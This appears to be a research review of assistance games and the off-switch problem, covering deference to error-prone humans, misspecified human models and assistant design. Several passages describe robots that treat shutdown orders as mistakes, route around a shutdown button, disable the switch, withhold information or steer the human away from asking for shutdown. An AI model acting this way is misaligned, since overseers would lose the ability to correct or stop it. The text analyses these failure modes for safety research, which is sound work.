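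Pooling the choices of different people can also make a reward model favour the answer that is worse on average, even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A by 2 units and 40 per cent prefer B by 5. Choosing B would give people 0.8 units more on average, since 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8. But the first group picks A 88 per cent of the time and the second group almost never does, so A wins 53 per cent of comparisons and the reward model scores it higher. A stronger preference barely changes the choices of someone who already picks the same answer nearly every time, so a majority with a mild preference can outweigh a minority with a strong one.

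An error in β can also cause harm here. Skalse and Abate's guarantee covers a single unknown β, but β can vary between pairs of answers because some are harder to compare than others. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 1, 0 and 2. A and B are easy to compare, with β = 3, so the log-odds in favour of A are 3. C and B are hard to compare, with β = 0.5, so the log-odds in favour of C are only 1. A reward model fitted to these two pairs gives A a score of 3 and C a score of 1 relative to B, so it wrongly ranks A above C. It predicts that people asked to compare A with C would choose A 88 per cent of the time. They would actually choose C more often than not, so developers could catch the error by also collecting comparisons of A with C.

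## Deferring to a human who makes mistakes

A robot with the wrong model of a person can do less harm if she is able to stop it. Whether it has reason to let her depends on how much it expects her decision to be worth. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this with a single choice. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. Both receive the same reward, and the robot has three options:

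- It can act without asking her, which earns U.
- It can switch itself off, which earns 0.
- It can wait. She then either lets it act, which earns U, or switches it off, which earns 0.

A rational human lets the robot act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting earns the larger of U and 0. For every U, this is at least as much as the robot would earn by acting (U) or by switching itself off (0), so waiting is also at least as good on average, whatever the robot believes about U. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting earns strictly more on average than either alternative.

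The proof relies on her decision depending on U, since the robot gains nothing by waiting for someone who presses the switch at random.

### How many mistakes the robot can tolerate

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. For any human, waiting is the robot's best option when

E[π(U)U] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average under the robot's belief. This is the same as requiring that the actions she would stop are worth 0 or less on average, and that those she would allow are worth 0 or more. In other words, the robot should defer if it would follow either of her decisions as advice.

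Suppose the robot's proposed action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, blocking it is worth 0, and the human decides wrongly with probability e. Deferring to the human has an expected value of 7(1 − e) − 3e = 7 − 10e, and acting without asking has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4. The robot should therefore defer only if e is below 0.3, which is also the probability that it would be wrong to act without asking. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot should defer to anyone who errs less often than it would.

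The robot also has to know e. If it thinks e is 0.1 when e is 0.4, it waits and earns 3 instead of 4. If it makes the opposite mistake, it acts and earns 4 instead of 6.

A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for the human to decide, and does worse by waiting if she might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

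Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow her to err more often on bad actions than on good ones, or the reverse. Let p be the probability that the action is good, g its average value if good, and h the average loss if bad. If she stops good actions with probability e₊ and allows bad ones with probability e₋, waiting earns

p(1 − e₊)g − (1 − p)e₋h.

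The printed theorem has 1 − e₋ where it should have e₋, but the proof has the correct term. Acting is better than waiting when pe₊g > (1 − p)(1 − e₋)h, that is, when the expected good the human would block exceeds the expected harm she would prevent.

The formula assumes that the human's errors don't depend on how much is at stake, although Wängberg and colleagues present it as a complete account for any kind of irrationality. Suppose good actions are worth 1 or 19, equally often, and she blocks every action worth 1 and allows every action worth 19. The formula uses the average value of 10 and an error rate of one half, so it values her decisions on good actions at 5, when they are really worth 9.5. A quantal-response human also errs mostly when little is at stake, so the formula undervalues her decisions in the same way.

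### A human who leaves it on, and one who looks only at immediate effects

Error rates on good and bad actions matter separately for a prior-anchored human whose default is to leave the robot on. If her default odds are 9 to 1, the odds that she allows an action are 9 × exp(κU). At κ = 0.1 she allows 96 per cent of the good actions in the example and 77 per cent of the bad ones. Waiting for her earns 4.42, so the robot defers. A human with the same κ and no default errs 27 per cent of the time on both kinds of action, and waiting for her earns only 4.31.

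The robot can also tolerate less careful choices from the anchored human. It defers to her if κ is above 0.047, compared with 0.085 without the default. She seldom uses the switch, so when she does, it is strong evidence that the action is bad. But nearly three times as many bad actions go ahead as without the default, so a robot's willingness to defer is a poor measure of how much safety the switch provides.

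With the opposite default, she loses control. If her default odds are 9 to 1 in favour of switching the robot off, waiting yields only 1.51 at κ = 0.1, so the robot acts without asking her.

A myopic human judges an action only by its immediate effects and allows it if they are good. The robot should defer to her only if those effects are a good enough guide to the action's total value, U. Suppose the immediate effects and U are jointly normally distributed, the immediate effects are equally likely to be good or bad, and the robot's belief about U has mean 4 and standard deviation 9.2, as in the example. Waiting then beats acting only if the correlation between the immediate effects and U is above 0.55. For normal beliefs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that the robot has a positive incentive to wait only if her approval becomes more likely, on average, as U rises.

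If a useful medical treatment always hurts at first, the human always stops it, so a robot that expects the treatment to do more good than harm has reason to bypass her. If an action is always pleasant at first, she always allows it, so waiting for her decision has the same result as acting without it, and the off switch gives her no protection.

### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

The off-switch game treats the robot's belief as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that forms its belief from the human's orders. In each round, the human orders an action, and the robot obeys or does something else. The orders are noisy, and each round is independent of the last.

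A robot that has the right model and always takes the best action under its current belief provably never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two robots act identically only if the human is rational. Otherwise, the first robot eventually obeys only when her order is optimal. Its long-run advantage over the obedient robot is larger when the human errs more, but it also learns more slowly from her.

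For example, suppose a person orders coffee or tea every morning. She prefers one of them by 1 unit, and β is 1, so she orders the one she prefers 73 per cent of the time. An obedient robot therefore brings the right drink 73 per cent of the time. A robot that infers her preference obeys the first order, because that order is its only evidence. If she orders coffee, coffee and then tea, it calculates a 73 per cent probability that she prefers coffee, and brings coffee even though she ordered tea. In time it will almost always bring the right drink.

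The comparison can reverse if the robot's model leaves something out. Suppose the person wants tea whenever she has slept badly, which is 27 per cent of the time, and always orders what she wants. The obedient robot is then always right. A robot whose model omits sleep sees the same proportion of tea orders as before, treats them as mistakes, and is right only 73 per cent of the time. It can't tell from this proportion that its model is wrong.

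Milli and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with ten actions and ten features. A robot whose model lacked some of the features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than an obedient robot. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still learned to do as well as possible. They conclude that it is safer to give the robot too many features than too few.

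As in the earlier results on IRL, a wrong β does no harm if the robot acts on the preferences that make the human's past orders most probable, but it can mislead a robot that also takes into account its initial belief about her preferences. The robot that relies only on her orders also obeys the first one whenever some possible preference would make that order optimal, provided the upper limit on its estimates is high.

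The robot can therefore test its model by obeying for an initial period and checking, for each order, whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had seen. If it often would have disobeyed, its model probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. With an initial period of ten orders, a robot using this test did better in simulation when features were missing and no worse when none were. But the test wouldn't catch the error about sleep, because either drink is a sensible first order for someone who prefers it.

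### When the robot's reward function is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes another error that the test would miss. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one when it tries to perform either. If the human always orders the good one, the robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, then performs the bad one in every later round.

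Carey's main examples concern an error in the robot's reward function. The true reward is 2 − 52θ if the robot takes a risky action and 1 if it takes a safe one, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the reward for the risky action as 2 + 52θ. When θ is 1, that robot calculates a reward of 54 but receives −50. This happens 5 per cent of the time and contributes −2.5 to the average reward. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

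Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but it thinks continuing is worth at least 2 whatever θ is. It assumes the human gives the best order except for rare random mistakes. No value of θ would make shutdown the best order, so the robot can only treat a shutdown order as one of those mistakes. The theorem about rational humans gives a robot a positive reason to wait only if it thinks the action might be bad. Being uncertain about the human's goal is not enough if every goal the robot considers favours the same action.

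If the programmers force the robot to shut down on command, the human can get 0.9 on average. She orders the safe action, which gives 1 if the robot is sound, and shuts the robot down if it is faulty, which gives 0. However, if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the shutdown button doesn't work, it takes that route.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates other problems. A large reward leads even robots that are working correctly to shut themselves down. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have expected makes it indifferent between shutting down and continuing, so even a tiny gain from avoiding the button is enough to make it do so. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on a small module that programmers can verify, instead of on the whole reward function and prior being right. The examples prove that deference can fail in this way, but Carey chose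 the error rate and the size of the loss, so they don't show how often it would happen.

### When the robot knows something she doesn't

Even a rational human and a robot with the right reward function may do better if the robot sometimes acts without asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code earns 0, and running it earns the following:

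| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The pair then earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does best if the robot runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, earning (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

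Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the system, the robot always waits if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the robot to run one type of code without asking. She can then infer from a request that the code is of the other type, and use her more detailed knowledge to decide whether it should run. The pair's average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

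These effects also occur with a human who doesn't consider why the robot has asked. Garber and colleagues classify her as a level-1 player, since their level-0 player acts at random. Giving this human more information can reduce the pair's reward, so a robot that could choose what she sees might have reason to withhold information from her. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

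### Preferences she can't rank

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines learning and deference in a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one. The human's message is a set of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to estimate her utilities, then finds an option that might improve on the status quo. It can adopt the option, do nothing, or let her decide. In both her message and her final decision, she chooses whichever option looks better after a normally distributed error.

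There are four cases:

| Human | Robot certain of her utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if her errors are small enough |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the robot to defer to a human who errs. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned the human's utilities from 30 noisy choices. A robot that used a single best estimate of those utilities never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did, even with rough approximations. If asking reduces utility, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a rational human. In the first example above, a loss of 1 from asking would lower the tolerable error rate from 0.3 to 0.2.

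They argue for incomplete preferences on the grounds that some apparent errors come from the way the robot asks. Suppose a new phone plan is better than the old one by 3 units on privacy and worse by 2 on cost, and the person has no settled view of how to trade one against the other. If the robot makes her choose, she might give privacy a weight that averages 0.5 but varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1, and give the rest to cost. The new plan's overall advantage is then 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so she picks it 84 per cent of the time. Her choices look inconsistent to the robot. If it is certain of her average weights, it treats the inconsistencies as errors and has no reason to defer.

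Benavoli and colleagues therefore let her say that she can't rank two options, and have the robot learn a separate utility for each consideration. They prove that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better overall on every consideration. But if the new plan is better on privacy and worse on cost, adopting it without asking isn't dominated either, so the robot still needs a rule for choosing when neither option is better. Allowing incomplete preferences also doesn't help when she makes real errors, because a robot that is certain still has no reason to defer to her.

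### When the robot has learned enough

If deference depends on uncertainty, a robot may stop deferring as it learns. In the first example, once the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. The same is true in the signalling game. If the robot expects a new option to be better by 4, with a standard deviation of 9.2, it should defer as long as the error in the human's comparison has a standard deviation below about 17. If the robot's standard deviation falls to 2 and it still expects a gain of 4, it should defer only if the standard deviation of the human's error is below 0.93.

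Garber and colleagues cite an earlier discussion of this objection under the name "problem of fully updated deference". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a related point, that a robot with another source of information may have reason to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. If the source were free and perfectly accurate, the robot would earn 7 in the first example. For any e above 0, that is more than it would earn by waiting.

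One reply is that a robot with the right model stops deferring to the human only when her decisions would make her worse off. This follows from the theorem of Milli and colleagues, but it does not protect her from the faulty robots in Carey's examples, which are just as confident.

Another reply is that a fully informed robot may still shut down when the human asks. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL robot does so under four conditions: it knows her values, it controls whether it shuts down, it knows everything she has observed, and she never asks for shutdown needlessly. The last condition excludes the people this objection is about, since anyone who makes mistakes will sometimes ask for shutdown needlessly.

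The robot may also never learn everything a person wants, because Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result implies that her behaviour alone isn't enough to determine it. But uncertainty about whether her decisions reflect her wishes is a reason against deferring. In the first example, a robot that gives probability q to her being perverse should treat q as an error rate and defer only if q is below 0.3.

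Even a small doubt can justify deferring to the human if the stakes are high. Suppose the robot is 99.9 per cent sure that an action is worth 10, but sees a 0.1 per cent chance that it loses 1,000. Acting is then worth 9.99 − 1 = 8.99 on average. If the human always stops the disaster, the robot should wait for her even if she also blocks up to 10 per cent of good actions. The robot can therefore learn what usually happens and still have reason to defer, as long as it considers the disaster possible and she can recognise it.

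Designers could also keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulation that this strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a robot whose deference doesn't depend on uncertainty. It first compares options by whether they comply with the human's shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience. A fixed bonus for compliance wouldn't guarantee this, because the gains from enough tasks could exceed it.

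However, the model takes her instruction as given, and complying scores the same whether she tells the robot to shut down or to carry on. A robot that could influence her instruction would therefore favour the one that lets it do better at the task, giving it a reason to keep her from asking for shutdown. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier paper on the same model, leaves repeated interactions, where such influence could matter most, to future work.

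## Designing an assistant for people who do not fit the model

Any assistant will meet people its model describes badly. Designers can respond by improving the robot's inferences about these people or by limiting the harm a wrong inference does. In the earlier waiting example, a short-sighted person takes a reward of 1 now instead of waiting two steps for a reward x. The true value of x is 3, but the robot initially gives 3 and 0.5 equal probability. If the robot assumes she is far-sighted, it infers that x is 0.5 and takes the 1 on her behalf.

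### Learning less when no goal fits

Sometimes what a person cares about is missing from the robot's list of possible goals. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup past someone. She pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot tracks only the cup's height above the table. Her push also lowers the arm a little, so the robot concludes that she wants the cup closer to the table.

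Their remedy assumes that people don't waste effort. Someone who only wanted the arm lower would push straight down. The robot therefore works out the smallest push u* that would have changed the features it tracks by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u. Its estimate of the rationality parameter is

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push and k is the number of independent directions in which she can push. Suppose k is 2 and she pushes 3 units sideways and 1 unit down. A push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so β̂ = 2/(2 × (10 − 1)), or about 0.11. If she pushes 1 unit down and only 0.2 sideways, β̂ is 25.

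The robot compares β̂ with values from earlier corrections whose purpose the researchers knew, to estimate the probability that the new correction concerns something on its list. It then learns from the correction in proportion to that probability.

Twelve people tested the method by correcting a real robot arm in four tasks. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its movements were significantly closer to the intended ones than with standard learning, and participants noticed less unwanted learning. When it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. But participants did not rate the new method significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not add the missing feature, so a robot that does not represent the cup's angle still carries the cup at the wrong angle.

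*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to whole demonstrations. Twelve people moved a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, a goal that wasn't on the robot's list. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every listed goal. From another, some paths that avoided the person also avoided a laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from such a path that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

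The robot also can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people choose. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's model predicted that they would lower it at once. A single demonstration therefore left the robot unsure, even though the goal was on its list. Low confidence is reasonable in either case, but it doesn't arise when a bias leads to the same choices as a different goal would. Each time the short-sighted person takes the 1, the robot's estimate of β rises, and so does its confidence in the wrong answer.

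A robot with low confidence can also ask for help. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own rationality parameter βᵢ, which measures how much attention the person pays to that feature. The probability of a path depends only on the products βᵢθᵢ, so the robot can't tell from the paths alone whether she neglected a feature (low βᵢ) or doesn't care about it (low θᵢ). The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names them, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. If she then keeps the cup away from the laptop, she does care about that feature and had neglected it before.

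In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after the robot asked about a particular feature improved the learned reward function by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's current behaviour made it worse by 0.016. The differences are statistically clear but small. The test conditions were also favourable, because the robot always named the right feature and the researchers had told participants what to care about. Someone without a settled view might invent a preference because the robot asked about it.

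In the simulations, the language model GPT-5.2 first removed features that a typical person wouldn't care about. The robot then has fewer questions to ask, but this could stop it from asking about an unusual wish. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to direct people's attention when the robot asks them to compare options.

### Inferring limits and goals together

A robot can also try to infer how far ahead a person looks. Suppose a share s of people look one step ahead and the rest are far-sighted. Far-sighted people take the 1 only if x is 0.5, while short-sighted people always take it. After seeing someone take the 1, the robot should give x = 3 a probability of s/(1 + s). Waiting is then worth 0.5 + 2.5s/(1 + s) on average, which is more than 1 if s is above ¼, so the robot needs only a rough estimate of s. Seeing the same person make the same choice again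 gives the robot no new information.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, apply this idea to people who differ in how long they plan. Each person has a budget b, the number of steps for which she runs a planning procedure before she acts. The model adds up the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) π(a | s, R, b),

where π gives the probability of action a in state s after b steps of planning with reward function R. The procedures improve their answer one step at a time, so a single run up to the largest budget also gives the predictions for every smaller one.

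The quantal-response model can't represent someone who prefers a particular exit from a maze but settles for another when the route is hard to find. Its probabilities depend on how good each option is, not on how hard it is to work that out. In simulated mazes, the budget model predicted 44 per cent of moves and the quantal-response model 20 per cent. However, the simulated people followed the budget model exactly, so the comparison favoured that model.

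With real people, the gains were tiny. In one game, a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. A listener using the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for one using quantal response and 83.3 per cent for one that took every description literally. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 per cent for a model that varied how much players relied on habit.

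The inferred budgets were more informative, rising with chess players' ratings and with the time they had for each move. In the colour game, a model of a purely literal speaker fitted the weakest pairs of players, while speakers in stronger pairs sometimes considered how the listener would interpret their words. An assistant could use such differences to decide whom to treat as a teacher, but Jacob and colleagues did not test this.

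*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people whose plans fail. A modelled person searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget runs out, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. The observing program keeps many hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and favours those that match the person's actions. In one example, a player uses a key on the first door towards a blue gem when she should have collected two other keys first. She can no longer reach the gem, but the program still infers that she wanted it.

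With three possible gems, the program identified the right one 74 per cent of the time after a quarter of the moves. A version of Bayesian IRL reached 44 per cent, even with the unrealistic advantage of seeing the whole path in advance. After three-quarters of the moves, the Bayesian IRL version led by 80 per cent to 74, and it also led at that stage in the three other test environments. Modelling limited planning therefore helps mostly with recognising goals early, which an assistant needs to do. On paths from five real people, the program was right 79 per cent of the time after three-quarters of the moves. The program still needs a short list of goals to choose from.

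Some mistakes follow a pattern. If two routes round a pillar are equally good and someone has gone left all nine times so far, the quantal-response model still gives her an even chance of going left on the tenth. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) instead uses a probability distribution over whole policies, which the robot updates as it watches her. A robot that initially treated every frequency of going left as equally likely would, after those nine trips, predict that she goes left again with probability 10/11.

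Their model predicted human behaviour and supported collaboration as well as models trained by imitation, and it needed far less data. But good predictions don't guarantee good inferences about goals. The more patterns a robot can attribute to habit, the less it can learn from each action about what the person wants. In the extreme case, Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies.

An assistant can also use what a person says as evidence of what she wants. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant in which a planner generates joint plans that the person might have in mind, and a language model estimates how likely she would be to say what she said given each plan. For example, someone who has put three plates on the table and asks for forks and knives probably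 wants three of each.

The assistant must not treat its own past actions as evidence of the person's goal. Otherwise, if it has stood still so far, it might conclude that she wants something that requires no help. In two simulated environments, the assistant was significantly more accurate and helpful than GPT-4V, a language model that could also interpret images, and it largely agreed with human raters. GPT-4V is several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much current models would gain from an explicit planner. The method assumes that the person plans for both of them and expects the assistant to carry out its share of the plan.

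### Advising instead of acting

All of these assistants act on what they infer, so a wrong inference can become a wrong action. In 2022 De Peuter and Kaski proposed an assistant that only gives advice and leaves the action to the person. She can refuse bad advice, and the assistant allows for the chance that a bias made her refuse good advice. In simulation, this scored higher than automating the task. Combining advice with automation scored higher still, but gave the person less protection against the assistant's wrong inferences.

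The protection depends on the previous section's condition for deference, that her decisions are a good enough guide to what is worth doing. In the waiting example, a robot that wrongly believes x is 0.5 advises her to take the 1. She agrees, because her short-sightedness leads her to the same choice. A robot that correctly believes x is 3 advises her to wait, and she refuses. Advice therefore protects her only from mistakes she doesn't share. To help with the others, the assistant has to change what she takes into account, for example by showing her what she would receive in two steps.

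Advice also takes time to evaluate, which is why Zhu and colleagues plan proposals around how hard they are to check.

### Changing the situation to learn more

If the robot could move the delayed reward, x, one step closer, the short-sighted person would see it. She would then wait if x were 3 and take the reward of 1 if x were 0.5, as a far-sighted person would. The robot could therefore learn from a single choice whether x is 3 or 0.5, which it could not learn from any number of choices in the original situation.

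*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a robot that learns by varying its policy. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy, and the human sees it and responds. In one test game, the two share a cart on a seven-by-seven grid with three rewards, whose locations only the human knows. The robot unlocks two doors at each step, and the human chooses where to move. Each robot policy creates a different maze, and the human's route through it rules out some of the places where the rewards might be.

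They prove that if the human is optimal and the robot can create any environment, some robot policy makes her response reveal the whole reward function, apart from its scale and an added constant. Few robots have that much control over their surroundings, so the practical algorithm instead picks a reward function that fits all her responses so far and follows the best policy for that function. If the function is wrong in a way that matters, her response can rule it out. The robot can therefore learn while it helps, without separate experiments.

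In simulation, observing the human in new mazes reduced regret much more than observing them further in the same maze, both with an optimal human and with a quantal-response human whose β was unknown to the robot. But when the human errs, the robot's best policy may depend on where the episode starts, which makes it harder to compute.

The method also assumes that the human knows the robot's whole policy before she acts, which is a demanding assumption when the machine is unfamiliar. Changing the environment doesn't remove the need for assumptions about how she chooses, because someone who maximises R behaves the same way in every maze as someone who minimises −R.

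### Training on many kinds of simulated people

A designer who doesn't know which model of the human is right can train the robot on several. If simulated human Hᵢ appears with probability wᵢ, training searches for the robot policy R with the highest average reward, Σ wᵢU(Hᵢ, R). The robot can learn to recognise what kind of person it is helping if her early actions reveal it.

Training a robot on a population of humans guarantees a good result only on average, only for that population, and only if the training succeeds. Chan and colleagues trained six robots in their slot-machine experiments, each for a different type of human. The one trained for the ε-greedy learner had the highest average gain over all six humans, 0.72 more than having no robot. A robot trained well on all six humans should do at least as well on average, since it could adopt that robot's policy. If it could recognise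 each human immediately, its average gain could reach 1.61, the figure when each human has the robot trained for her.

But even the ε-greedy robot harmed the Gittins learner, and each of the other five robots did more harm to someone in the population. A designer who wanted to avoid harming anyone would choose a robot that just pulls whichever arm the human requests, though its gain would be zero.

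The guarantee weakens quickly for people outside the simulated population. If a new person matches a particular simulated human's action with probability 99 per cent at each step, the two behave identically over 50 steps with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. Training does not limit how badly the robot can do in the remaining cases. A real person's differences may well be harmless, but only testing can show whether they are.

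It is useful to test the robot on kinds of people that its design didn't anticipate, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did with their 2020 program. In the gem game, the program's accuracy was 73 per cent on simulated players who matched its assumptions, but 53 per cent on those who gave up planning sooner. It did better on real players, at 79 per cent. In a word-building game, its accuracy was lower on real players than on players who matched its assumptions, at 73 per cent compared with 87.

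The best evidence with people comes from a simpler problem, in which both players know the goal. In 2021 Strouse and colleagues trained partners for the cooking game Overcooked with a population of simulated players of varying skill. People scored higher with these partners than with partners trained only with copies of themselves. But the experiment doesn't show that a varied population helps a robot infer a goal it doesn't know. Laidlaw and colleagues hid the goal from AssistanceZero, but trained each assistant with only one simulated human.

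### Keeping options open

Du and colleagues in 2020, and Myers and colleagues in 2024, proposed assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment without inferring her goal. Empowerment measures how much her actions can influence what happens next. If the outcome of every action is certain, it is log₂ of the number of states she can reach. Someone who can enter two rooms has 1 bit of empowerment, and if the assistant unlocks two more rooms, she has 2 bits.

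This avoids every error that comes from misreading her behaviour. Du and colleagues tested a simplified version of the measure with people controlling a simulated craft. Myers and colleagues made the approach practical in larger environments and tested it in simulations, including Overcooked.

Preserving options can still go wrong, especially for people who choose imperfectly. Suppose a quantal-response human with β = 2 has one option worth 1, and every other option is worth 0. With one alternative, she picks the valuable option 88 per cent of the time. If the robot adds eight more worthless options, her empowerment rises from 1 bit to 3.3 bits, but she picks the valuable one only 45 per cent of the time.

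Finishing a task often means giving up options. Someone who wants a cake has to use up her flour, but a robot that values only the options she has left has a reason to save the flour. Some people also want fewer options, such as someone who takes a longer route to avoid passing a donut shop. When two people share a kitchen, giving one of them more control may leave the other with less.

In the waiting example, the robot leaves both rewards available and the person takes the reward of 1. The person does only as well as they would without an assistant.

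### How the methods compare

| Method | What it assumes about the human | Tested with real people? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn less when no goal fits | She pursues her goal without much wasted effort | Yes, 12 people correcting a robot arm |
| Name the uncertain feature and ask | She can demonstrate what she wants once she attends to it | Yes, 12 people, with the right feature always named |
| Infer limits and goals together | Her limits or habits belong to a family that the robot can model | Mainly on how well the models predict people's behaviour or match their judgments |
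| Advise and let her decide | She can recognise bad advice | No, simulation only |
| Vary the robot's policy | She knows the policy and responds optimally or with quantal-response noise | No, simulation only |
| Train on varied simulated humans | She resembles someone in the population | Yes, but with a goal that both players knew |
| Preserve options | She can make good use of extra options | Yes, in a simulated control task |

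The methods can complement one another. A robot that infers a person's limits and goals together still needs a way to detect when no combination of the two fits the person's behavior. It can then vary its policy or ask a question to distinguish between explanations that its existing observations support equally.

### Easy to teach or quick to understand

Designers also have to decide how much the robot should infer from people's actions. If it interprets each action in the same simple way, it is predictable, so people can learn by trial and error how to get what they want from it. Inferring more may let the robot work from fewer signals, but it then relies more on its model of the person and may respond differently to the same action as that model changes.

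The share of people who must teach before a pragmatic robot is worth using depends on the task, and the share who do teach probably does too. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the colour game by difficulty, speakers seemed to consider the listener only in the hardest rounds. The evidence is weak, because the model with this grouping was slightly worse than quantal response at identifying the intended colour. If the pattern is real, the same person teaches in some tasks and not in others, so a robot that always expects teaching, or never does, will misread them in some tasks.

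Simple robots aren't necessarily easy to teach, either. In Merker and colleagues' study, participants gave no better demonstrations after watching the robot act on what it had learned than with no guidance. They did better when the robot reported what it was uncertain about. People may need even a simple robot explained to them before they can correct it.

The case for interpreting more is stronger for spoken requests, because people routinely leave out details that the context supplies. If someone asks for "the red key" and there are three red keys, a literal assistant may fetch the wrong one. Requiring complete instructions would avoid that mistake but give the person more work.

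An assistant can reduce the conflict by interpreting freely and then saying what it concluded before it acts. A person who hears that it is about to fetch three forks and three knives can correct the number without knowing how the assistant arrived at it. This adds an exchange each time, and it doesn't catch mistakes that she shares with the assistant. The studies with robot arms gave people only a few attempts with each version, so it is still unknown whether they would do better with a simple robot after long practice.
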